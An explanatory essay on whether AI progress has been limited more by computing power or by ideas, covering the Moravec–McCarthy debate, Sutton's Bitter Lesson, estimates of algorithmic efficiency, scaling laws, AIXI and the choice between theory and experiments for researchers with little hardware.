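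Language models also need much more text than people do. In the discussion of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, one commenter estimated that people learn from the equivalent of a few billion tokens, at least a hundred times fewer than the models of 2022. Others doubted the comparison was fair. A person's senses supply perhaps a million bits per second, or 10¹⁵ bits over 30 years, far more than the text used to train GPT-3. Evolution may also have given newborns a head start. The first commenter replied that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. The genome's size limits how much information evolution supplied, but finding even a short set of instructions can take an enormous search, which is why the lifetime and evolution anchors are so far apart.

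AI systems can already do a great deal with this computation. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes them completing very large software engineering jobs when the results are easy to check. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* still forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Work that is hard to check and jobs that take months to learn are more demanding tests.

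Neither the successes nor the failures confirm a brain estimate. If a model running at 10¹³ FLOP/s does a programming job as well as an engineer, then 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough for that job. The engineer's brain might still perform 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because it uses a less efficient method or because most of its activity has nothing to do with programming.

If the model fails, it will be hard to tell why. The brain may perform more computation than Carlsmith estimated, so that 500 "lifetimes" of training were really only a few. The model may be too small, its training method may waste most of the operations, or its data may lack the experience the job requires. Even a larger training run that succeeded wouldn't show which explanation was right, because developers usually increase the model's size and data and improve the algorithms at the same time.

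## Moravec and McCarthy on whether AI lacked power or ideas

AI researchers were already arguing in 1976 about how to tell a shortage of computing power from a shortage of ideas. Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford's AI laboratory, thought the field mainly lacked computing power, while his adviser John McCarthy, who had named the field, thought it mainly lacked ideas.

### Moravec's case for more power

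Moravec compared the PDP-10 with the brain and concluded that AI researchers' computers were about a million times too weak. In practice, researchers had even less power available. Moravec reckoned that someone who shared the machine with other users and wrote in an interpreted language, which is easier to program in but slower, might get only a thousandth of its capacity.

Moravec argued that the shortage of computing power was distorting research. He thought researchers already knew how to solve most AI problems by brute force, meaning with an enormous amount of computation, but had no machine that could do it. They therefore spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation, even where they had no evidence that any existed. With more power, they could run several rival schemes, compare the results and improve the best one. Computers could also take over some of the programmers'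 work, for example by turning carelessly written code into fast code. Moravec expected this approach to lead to systems as efficient as any that theory could produce, and to get there sooner.

Moravec's main analogy was flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people managed it, just as animals show that intelligence is possible. Builders with weak engines, such as Samuel Langley with his steam-powered aircraft, found flight extremely difficult. With a powerful enough engine even a bad aeroplane flies, and its builders can learn aerodynamics from flying it. Moravec joked that with enough power a shingle will fly. But the analogy assumes that power makes up for bad design in programs as it does in aircraft. A program that takes the wrong approach to a problem may get no closer to the answer on a faster computer.

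Moravec proposed to get the computing power by joining many cheap processors. A small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000. He estimated that a million of them would roughly match a brain, and they would have cost a billion dollars. He expected that price to fall to a million dollars within ten years.

The processors also had to exchange data, so Moravec adapted a sorting network designed by K. E. Batcher. At regular intervals, each processor would send one message labelled with a destination and a priority. The network would sort the messages by destination, deliver the most urgent one to each processor and notify each sender whether its message had been delivered. The network hardware needed per processor grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of processors, so going from a thousand processors to a million would only quadruple it.

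Moravec later recalled imagining a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars over ten years, in which researchers would develop the algorithms on the machine as it grew, but no such project followed. In 1976 he partly blamed snobbery for the lack of interest in hardware. Many leading researchers, he wrote, wanted AI to be like theoretical physics, so that once someone discovered the laws of intelligence, building the machine would be trivial. He asked where space travel would be if rocket engineers had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets.

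### McCarthy's 44-hour test

McCarthy (1976) replied within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He held that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. He also thought that a billion times more power, a thousand times what Moravec sought, might not be enough with the ideas AI had at the time. Yet he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

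They therefore disagreed less about whether to build faster computers than about how much researchers already knew. McCarthy called it "simply false" that brute-force solutions were known for most AI problems, and he used Moravec's own figures for vision to show why. By those figures, the visual system applies about a thousand simple operators to each million-point image, and a PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for each operator:

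1,000 operators × 160 seconds = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

On the KL-10, a newer model, it would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If vision lacked only speed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it in slow motion, by letting the computer work on one picture for two days.

Nobody could do this, because they didn't know which thousand operators to apply or how to turn the results into a description of the scene. Moravec had estimated how much computation was needed without specifying a program to do it. The test seems to refute the claim that computer vision in 1976 lacked only speed.

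It doesn't show that the PDP-10 was adequate for research, however. Memory may have been a problem, since a million-point picture at eight bits per point takes up 8 million bits, and the PDP-10's main memory held only 9.4 million. Moravec himself had noted that the picture might not fit. But the laboratory's disk could transfer 6.4 million bits per second, so reading a picture and writing back the result would have added only 2.5 seconds to each operator's 160 seconds. Memory would have been a serious obstacle only for a program that had to keep many intermediate results at hand or consult a large store of knowledge.

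The number of trials matters more. At 44 hours per picture, a researcher with sole use of a PDP-10 could process about 200 pictures a year. If judging a new version of the program took 100 pictures, the researcher could test two versions a year. A machine a million times faster would process those 100 pictures in 16 seconds.

These requirements are far apart for the image-recognition network ResNet-152. If a PDP-10 could have done one FLOP per instruction, which is generous, it could have run the network on one picture, which takes 10¹⁰ FLOPs, in under three hours. That is well within McCarthy's limit. Training the network, which takes 10¹⁹ FLOPs, would have taken the same machine over 300,000 years. Leaving memory aside, McCarthy was right that the computers of 1976 were fast enough to run a program that recognises objects. But researchers eventually got such a program by training it, which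 required roughly the millionfold increase Moravec wanted. Even a machine a million times faster than the PDP-10 would have taken about four months to train ResNet-152 once.

### Whether AI kept pace with its hardware

By 1998 Moravec had two more decades of evidence, and he blamed much of AI's slow progress on a lack of computing power. General computing power had grown 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program roughly doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and computers began to read text, transcribe speech and drive vehicles across the country. Chess programs had improved steadily throughout, and computer companies had lent their largest machines to run them because chess was prestigious. Moravec credited the improvement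 to a few good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a program could examine.

Moravec's example from mathematics shows how speed and ideas interact. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS it would have needed almost five years. By McCarthy's standard the older machines were adequate, but few researchers would have started a run that long without knowing whether it would work.

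The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had chosen favourable examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because speed seemed to be the limit. They worked instead on problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and progress in chess is weak evidence about those. Moravec replied that most human know-how is unconscious and requires both great speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He thereby partly conceded the point, since a faster processor doesn't supply the knowledge. When Hanson pressed him, he allowed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power, but he maintained that hardware was limiting progress at the time.

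Hanson also asked whether progress depended on the power of the typical researcher's computer. If it did, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec responded with a simple model in which a researcher and a basic computer each cost $100,000 a year, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs a million times the power of the first year's basic machine.

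| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year in which it is enough for human-level AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 basic computer | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Counting the salaries saved, which he left out, would bring the later rows forward by up to a year. Firing 99 percent of the researchers gains only six years, and Moravec doubted that the remaining ten could make all the necessary discoveries in time, since many discoveries depend on luck, and luck is more likely when more people are trying. He thus admitted that hardware could stop being the limit if there were too few people to use it. Hanson answered that the model still needed what economists call a production function, in this case a formula for the rate of successful trials given any number of researchers and any amount of computing power.

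Moravec also found that joining cheap processors was harder than he had hoped. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. Communication delays limited the program to about 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of his desktop workstation. Joining many processors eventually worked, and the largest data centers now have the capacity of several hundred thousand H100 chips.

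### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

The dispute returned in a different form two decades later, when Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that, across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, programs based on deep search defeated the world champion while most researchers were trying to capture how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, in programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

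Richard Sutton, who is known for his work on programs that learn from rewards, thought researchers kept making the mistake of building knowledge into their programs because doing so produces results within the length of a typical project. Progress then levels off, while computers keep getting faster. Moravec had a similar complaint, that scarce computing power distorts research.

But search and learning are ideas too, and Sutton's claim is about which ideas improve as computers get faster. His account of vision partly supports McCarthy. Moravec had pictured vision as a thousand layers of simple operators such as edge detectors, and Sutton lists searching for edges among the approaches researchers have since discarded. More computing power might have done little for Moravec's scheme until somebody found a way for the program to learn its own operators.

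Sutton gave the falling price of computation as the ultimate reason for his lesson. In the last decade, however, rising spending has mattered more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and hardware investment about 2.5-fold. Together they allowed the largest training runs to grow about fourfold a year, or roughly a millionfold in ten years. A researcher whose budget stayed the same could buy only about 60 times as much computation at the end of those ten years as at the start.

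The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), arguing that the successful learning systems also relied on a great deal of human ingenuity. Image-recognition networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture because their designers knew that an object can appear anywhere in it. A network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's structure and collect and label its training pictures. Even with this help, the networks lacked some useful knowledge. One trained for driving classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red.

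Sutton and Brooks agree on the facts about the filters. Sutton accepts that modern vision networks build in a few such assumptions, but he opposes building in detailed knowledge of objects and space. Brooks wanted to count the total cost of a solution, including human work and energy, instead of only the part that more computing power replaces. That seems the right way to compare methods, and it lets the answer change as computation gets cheaper relative to people's time.

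His forecasts did less well. He correctly warned that training was becoming too expensive for individuals and universities, but he also thought this kind of progress was unsustainable, partly because chips were improving more slowly. The companies have so far sustained it by spending more.

### Measuring the gains from better methods

Sutton and Brooks argued from examples, but researchers have also tried to measure the contribution of better methods. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computation to train a system to a fixed level of performance. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that training a network to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

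Later estimates vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) each collect several. The lowest figure in the table comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, and the highest from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Reported by |
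| --- | --- | --- |
| Training with the data and model size held fixed | 1.6-fold | Gundlach |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Cost of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
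| All improvements to models, not only pretraining | 3.5-fold or 10-fold | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Cheapest training run to reach each level of capability | 60-fold | MIRI |

Over five years, a gain of 1.6-fold a year reduces the computation needed about tenfold, while a gain of tenfold a year reduces it 100,000-fold. The individual estimates are imprecise. The one for pretraining corresponds to the computation halving every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

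Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates include different kinds of improvement. Gundlach's 1.6-fold estimate leaves out better training data, which some researchers consider the main source of progress. Estimates for pretraining leave out later stages, such as training models to reason at length before they answer. By one estimate, that change alone improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would have, though it makes them much more expensive to run.

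MIRI's figure instead measures how quickly others can catch up with a leading model. MIRI tracked the least training computation that any model had used so far to reach each level of capability, and measured how fast that minimum fell. But those who catch up may have advantages the leader lacked. For example, a small model can learn partly from the output of a larger one, and the small model's total then omits the computation that went into the larger. MIRI's overall figure also depends on subjective weights for the different levels of capability.

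Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that put the halving time at six to eight months. One comes from published training runs, another from the prices of running models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. They may measure different things despite giving similar numbers. Better data would help, but the computation used to train leading models since 2024 is uncertain.

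### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates a gain of about sixfold a year, assumes this in its main calculation but acknowledges that the assumption may be wrong. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

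They started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed recent improvements from a small model one at a time, most had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, roughly 290 times less than the 22,000-fold estimate.

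Most of the gap may come from a change in design. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. Transformers replaced them and let each word draw directly on the others. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one.

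Suppose that after C operations of training, the LSTM's avoidable error is proportional to C⁻ᵃ and the transformer's is proportional to C⁻ᵇ, where b is larger than a. The factor by which the transformer saves computation then grows in proportion to C raised to the power 1 − a/b. If a/b were 0.75, every 10,000-fold increase in training would multiply this factor by ten.

Extending their measured trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical scale for 2023, they estimated these gains:

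| Change | Gain in efficiency at the scale of 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data (the Chinchilla result) | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

This leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, they estimated that better methods might yield only a 20-fold gain over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. That comparison leaves out better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens. By their rough estimates, including these would again make the gain from methods larger than the gain from hardware.

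The large figures depend on extrapolating far beyond the experiments, whose biggest model had 29 million parameters. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTMs. Some progress at modest scale has been fast. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

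If the main finding holds, nobody can say what share of AI's progress came from ideas and what share from computing power, because the value of an idea depends on how much computing power is available. The finding also gives Moravec's strategic argument its best support. A method that looks only slightly better, or even worse, on a small computer may turn out to be much better on a large one, so researchers with weak machines may reject the right idea after testing it fairly. McCarthy's point also holds, since a developer who kept using LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times more computation in 2023 to get the same result.

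AI companies now spend much of their computing power on the kind of experiment Moravec wanted. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments used the rest. But Hanson's production function is still unknown. Staff at the leading companies have grown about two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold, which makes their effects hard to separate. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive. A company could test this most directly by randomly varying the number of people and the amount of computing power it gives each research team. Since that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation,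 or both.

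## The case for theory over code when hardware is scarce

Most researchers can't double the computation they use. Someone outside the few companies with large data centers has to decide what to do with a small machine, and one piece of advice is to work on theory now and leave the code for later. Theory here means work on what intelligence is and which methods could produce it, done without running large programs. Code means building and testing working systems. The argument for this advice has five premises:

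1. A human-level system needs at least N operations per second.
2. The researcher has far fewer than N.
3. Programs that run far below N teach little about N.
4. Theory can advance without the hardware.
5. The hardware will arrive anyway, whatever the researcher does.

If all five are true, the researcher seems to lose little by postponing the code, and will have a theory ready when the hardware becomes available.

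The argument has a gap. The researcher wants to know which methods work, and a small program might show that even if it reveals nothing about N. To support the conclusion, the third premise has to be the much stronger claim that researchers can learn little from small programs about how to build a human-level system.

### Positions in the AGI community

People in the AGI community have mostly held parts of the argument. In July 1999, in the thread *Neurons vs. Transistors (IA vs. AI)*, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum about future technology, discussed whether a design is worth anything before it runs. One member had designed an AI on paper and used the design to guess what hardware it would need. Another called such a design "computational and logical poetry", useless until somebody could apply it. The designer asked whether he was really supposed to write and run an entire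 AI before estimating its hardware.

Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) is a long theoretical design of this kind. It describes a mind at five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky blamed AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. Moravec had also mocked AI researchers for imitating physics, but he wanted faster computers, whereas Yudkowsky wanted deeper and more complicated designs.

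Ben Goertzel, who led the Novamente and OpenCog projects, came to theory partly by necessity. In *what would it take to move rapidly* (2010), he wrote that years without a large programming team had been frustrating but had given him and his colleagues time to improve the design. They had built perhaps 40 percent of it, mostly the parts useful for the company's paid work. Peter Voss, another AGI developer, did research before he built prototypes. In an interview with Intel, he blamed the enormous computing needs of current systems on attempts to get intelligence by brute force.

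Others wanted to build at once. Porter (2008), in *What Sort of Hardware $33K and $850K Buys Today*, priced machines for the AGI mailing list. The larger sum bought 24 servers with three terabytes of memory between them, which he compared with a rat's brain. A rat's cortex covers about 600 square millimetres, with roughly 10⁵ neurons under each and 10⁴ synapses per neuron:

600 × 10⁵ × 10⁴ = 6 × 10¹¹ synapses

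That left five bytes of memory for each synapse. Speed was a bigger problem. If every neuron fired once per second, the machine would have to update 6 × 10¹¹ synapses a second, but it could make only about 4 × 10⁹ updates a second at scattered places in memory. Porter still thought these machines were good enough to test many AGI ideas, and he hoped that tens or hundreds of student projects would soon have the $33,000 version.

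Porter had believed since 1970 that human-level AI needs many terabytes of memory. He therefore accepted that researchers were short of hardware, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Richard Loosemore, another member of the list, asked Porter whether he had ever calculated the number of concepts in a brain or experiences in a lifetime. Loosemore thought the problem was that nobody understood how to build a mind, and he said people had been promising quick results from better hardware every year since 1970.

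OpenCog is an example of building early with modest resources. Its 2011 schedule projected human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021. Matt Mahoney reviewed the project in January 2019 and found that the vision and program-learning components had never run on hardware powerful enough for more than toy problems. But the language component had the usual weaknesses of hand-written rules, and nobody had ever integrated the knowledge store with the rest. More hardware would have fixed only some of these problems. Linas Vepstas, one of the original developers, compared AGI research to astronomy, where anyone can enjoy a pair of binoculars but important discoveries need a Hubble telescope.

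### How much computation the researcher lacks

The first premise depends on the minimum computation an AGI needs, but nearly all estimates based on the brain give only an amount that would be sufficient. Kurzweil called adequate hardware "necessary but not sufficient". An AGI does need some hardware, but that doesn't show it needs his 10¹⁶ operations per second.

To prove a minimum, someone would have to show that no possible program could reach human-level intelligence with less computation. Computer scientists can seldom prove useful limits of this kind even for precisely defined mathematical problems, and nobody has a precise definition of human-level intelligence. The premise is easier to defend if N is the computation needed by the best method anyone is likely to find soon. But then N depends on what theorists and programmers discover, so researchers can't take it from estimates of the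 brain's computation.

Whether the researcher has less than N also depends on the estimate. The table compares several estimates of the brain's computation with one H100 chip, which peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The last column assumes that the computation a fixed budget buys keeps growing by a factor of 1.5 each year.

| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | One H100 | Years until the same money buys enough |
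| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 100 times faster than necessary | 0 |
| 10¹⁵ | just fast enough | 0 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 times too slow | 11 |
| 10²¹ | a million times too slow | 34 |

The table leaves out memory, and a single chip also has too little of it. The hardware shortage is clearer for training, since one H100 would need about 32 years to perform the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime.

In October 2007, Mahoney wrote that AI had, in hindsight, always lacked hardware, but that researchers had not known this at any time since the 1950s. He thought a good estimate of how much computation AI needs would mainly help people avoid expensive mistakes, such as Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, and Blocks World, a simulated table of toy blocks that early AI programs could discuss and rearrange.

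### What small programs can teach

The history of neural networks is the best evidence that small programs can mislead researchers about an idea's worth. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better. By her account, researchers invented backpropagation, the usual method for working out how to adjust a network's weights, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. They had most of the other parts of modern image recognition by 1989. The field as a whole accepted deep networks only around three decades after the components existed.

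The delay came largely from the type of computer. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The ordinary processors of the time did this one step at a time and often sat idle until data arrived from memory. The special machines that AI laboratories built in the 1980s were mostly designed for logic programs, and companies couldn't sell enough chips designed for neural networks to keep making them. Graphics chips, developed for video games, are good at doing many simple multiplications at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to train networks on them. Hooker compares two papers on recognising cats: in 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

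Judging neural networks by the performance of typical programs in 1995 would have badly underrated them, though the small programs did provide useful evidence. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network with about 10,000 adjustable weights to read handwritten digits, over three days on a workstation. The network slid small filters across the image and learned them by backpropagation. AlexNet, which started the boom in image recognition in 2012, did the same with about 60 million weights. The method had already worked on a computer far too weak to recognise ordinary photographs, but nobody could tell in 1989 how much better it would get.

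Researchers now have a way to estimate that. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. When neither the model's size nor the amount of data held it back, the loss followed a simple rule, with C for the training computation:

loss ∝ C⁻⁰·⁰⁵

Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11 percent, because 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ is 0.89. Halving the loss takes a millionfold increase in computation. The improvement is slow but regular, so a researcher can plot the results of several small runs and extend the line to predict the result of a large one. OpenAI did this before it finished GPT-4, using runs with no more than a thousandth of the computation to predict the model's final loss and how often it would solve a set of programming problems.

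These results refute the strong form of the third premise, at least for methods that improve smoothly, but not the original form. A scaling law can predict the loss of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, but nobody knows what loss corresponds to human-level ability, so we can't determine N from the small runs.

Small runs also have to be chosen carefully. A comparison at one size can favour the method that is worse at larger sizes, as happens if a transformer's advantage over an older network grows with scale. Comparing how fast two methods improve over several sizes can reveal this, but even small runs can require a lot of computation. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A test run a thousandth of that size would take one H100 about eight months at its peak speed.

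### Solving the problem with unlimited computation

The clearest way to do theory without hardware is to assume unlimited computing power. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the Alignment Forum, takes its main example from Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess. Shannon described a program that would play perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option. Draw rules keep every game finite, so the procedure must end.

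Shannon estimated that chess offers about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves and that a typical game has 40 pairs, which gives 10¹²⁰ possible games. If Meta's Prometheus could check one game per operation, it would need about 10⁹¹ years to check them all. Shannon therefore went on to describe a practical program, which looks only a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a rough formula.

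Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)* contrasts this with an essay by Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess. Poe saw that the number of possible moves explodes, but he didn't have the concept of a search tree, so he had no idea what a chess program would do. Shannon's perfect program removed that confusion, although a computer didn't beat the world champion until 47 years later. Arbital concludes that anyone who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power can't solve it with less.

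Marcus Hutter did something similar for intelligence in general. His AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, is a mathematical description of an agent that receives observations and rewards and tries to collect as much reward as possible. At each step, it:

- considers every computer program that would have produced everything it has observed so far;
- gives each program a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is the program's length in bits, so that simple explanations count for more;
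- uses the weighted programs to predict the rewards that would follow each action, assuming it also chooses well later;
- takes the action with the highest expected total.

No computer can run AIXI, because it considers infinitely many programs and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever finish. Limiting their length doesn't help much. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, the length of 12 characters of text, and Prometheus would need 27 years to perform one operation for each.

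Chess programmers could turn Shannon's perfect player into a useful one by looking fewer moves ahead, but nobody has found an equally good way to approximate AIXI. In 2009, Joel Veness, Hutter and others built an approximation that learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a simplified Pac-Man. One critic on the forum LessWrong complained that the difference between infinity and any finite number is still infinity, and that AIXI had been no use for building real AI.

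Hutter's theory makes prediction central to intelligence and ties good prediction to short descriptions. Mahoney spent years testing the same connection through text compression, and language models get most of their abilities from learning to predict text. The theory pointed towards a good goal for training, though it didn't show that a transformer would be the way to reach it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, adopted this approach as a policy. MIRI (2015) chose its problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for example with lots of computing power and very simple goals. It then kept the problems that mathematicians could work on immediately, that ordinary AI research was likely to neglect, and that people couldn't safely leave to a machine. AIXI, for example,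 is defined as separate from the world it predicts, so it can't represent the possibility that something will destroy the computer it runs on. More computation doesn't fix this mistake, because it is in the definition.

The objection to the whole method is that theory without experiments may address the wrong problem. Another LessWrong reader doubted that general intelligence would resemble the simple models MIRI studied, and asked what use a safety proof for those models would be. A defender suggested designing a safe agent that relies on perfect prediction, then checking how well practical learning methods could replace the perfect predictor. That would work only if the design stayed safe when its predictions were slightly wrong, which somebody would have to show.

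Yudkowsky's 2002 theory illustrates the risk. He warned against using neural networks and other general-purpose methods in place of carefully designed, specialised parts, and he thought earlier AI had failed partly because it left out the senses. Language models later acquired a wide range of abilities from text, using one fairly uniform design with very little built-in structure. They may still lack something his theory includes, but few people working from the theory alone would have tried language models.

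MIRI itself moved towards code. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Soares (2018) wanted to attack the same confusions "with software and experimentation". Two years later, MIRI announced that this work had largely failed too.

Even correct theory can be wasted if it comes too early. In 1837, Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer with memory and conditional branching, but he couldn't get parts made precisely enough to build it. Hooker writes that no continuous path led from Babbage's ideas to modern computers. Engineers rediscovered the ideas about a century later, once they had the tools to show that the ideas worked.

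### Whether to wait for the hardware

Hardware has kept improving for seventy years, but the fifth premise is less safe for a lone researcher. Much of the recent growth in computation came from higher spending, which helps only the companies that spend. Hooker also warns that, with Moore's law ending, more computation is no longer guaranteed. Designers now improve chips largely by specialising them for methods that are already commercially successful. When she wrote, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so few companies will design one for an unproven theory.

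The hardware that arrives may therefore be the wrong kind. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers may likewise hold back other kinds of language model, such as text diffusion models, which produce a whole passage at once and then refine it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to anticipate new hardware and write algorithms for it before it is widely available. This is sensible advice for theorists too, since a theory that can't use the chips of 2035 will be delayed again until suitable hardware exists.

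Waiting is sometimes the right decision even for someone who only wants to run a program. Suppose a run would take T years on the hardware a researcher can afford today, and the same money buys 1.5 times as much computation each year. If the researcher waits t years before buying, the result arrives after:

t + T ÷ 1.5ᵗ years

This total is smallest when the remaining run takes 1 ÷ ln 1.5, or about two and a half years. A longer run finishes soonest if the researcher waits until it would take only that long. For the 32-year run on one H100, that means starting in a little over six years and finishing in under nine. The researcher has those six years free for theory, which is the best case for the five-premise argument. If better algorithms also reduce the computation needed 2.7-fold a year, one of the estimates for language models, the wait falls to less than three years. But researchers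 find better algorithms mostly by running experiments, so these improvements won't appear if everyone waits.

### Other ways to cope

The Chinese company DeepSeek responded to scarcity with more efficient code. American export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. According to its technical report of December 2024, the company:

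- divided the network into many "experts" and used only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters for each token;
- did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers;
- reserved part of each chip for moving data, so that the slow connections rarely held up the calculation.

DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. V3 matched or beat the Llama model on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only V3's final run, not the experiments that preceded it.

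DeepSeek is a good argument for working on code when hardware is scarce, but its hardware wasn't scarce in the sense the five premises require. The company was short of computation compared with its American rivals, but its 2,048 chips had a combined peak of about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, well above most estimates of what it takes to run a brain. Someone with a single chip couldn't have tested most of DeepSeek's improvements at the scale where they matter.

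Researchers can also choose smaller problems, which are worth solving if the solutions can grow with the hardware. Reading digits was a good choice because the network learned its own filters, and the same procedure could later learn from photographs. Blocks World was a bad choice because its programs relied on hand-written knowledge of a few blocks, which didn't help with other problems. Sutton's lesson about general methods is therefore useful even to people with very little computation.

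Pooling scattered machines works well for jobs that can be split into independent pieces. Volunteers on Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, together provided more than 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2020. Their computers could work for hours without exchanging data. Training one neural network usually requires constant communication between machines, so it works poorly on scattered ones. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect nevertheless trained a 10-billion-parameter model on computers spread over three continents, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of what Grok-3 took.

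### Whether research labour can replace computation

Choosing theory amounts to using more thought in place of experiments. Economists describe how far one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it for AI research. With K for research computation, L for labour and γ for the weight on computation, they assumed that research effort is:

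F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The value of σ matters a great deal to a team with little computing power. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and the team has a hundredth of its rivals' computing power.

| Elasticity | Output with the same number of people | People needed to match the rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 30 percent | 3.6 times as many |
| 0.5 | 2 percent | no number is enough |

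If σ is above 1, clever people can make up for missing computation by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, progress soon stops without more computation, however many people think about the problem.

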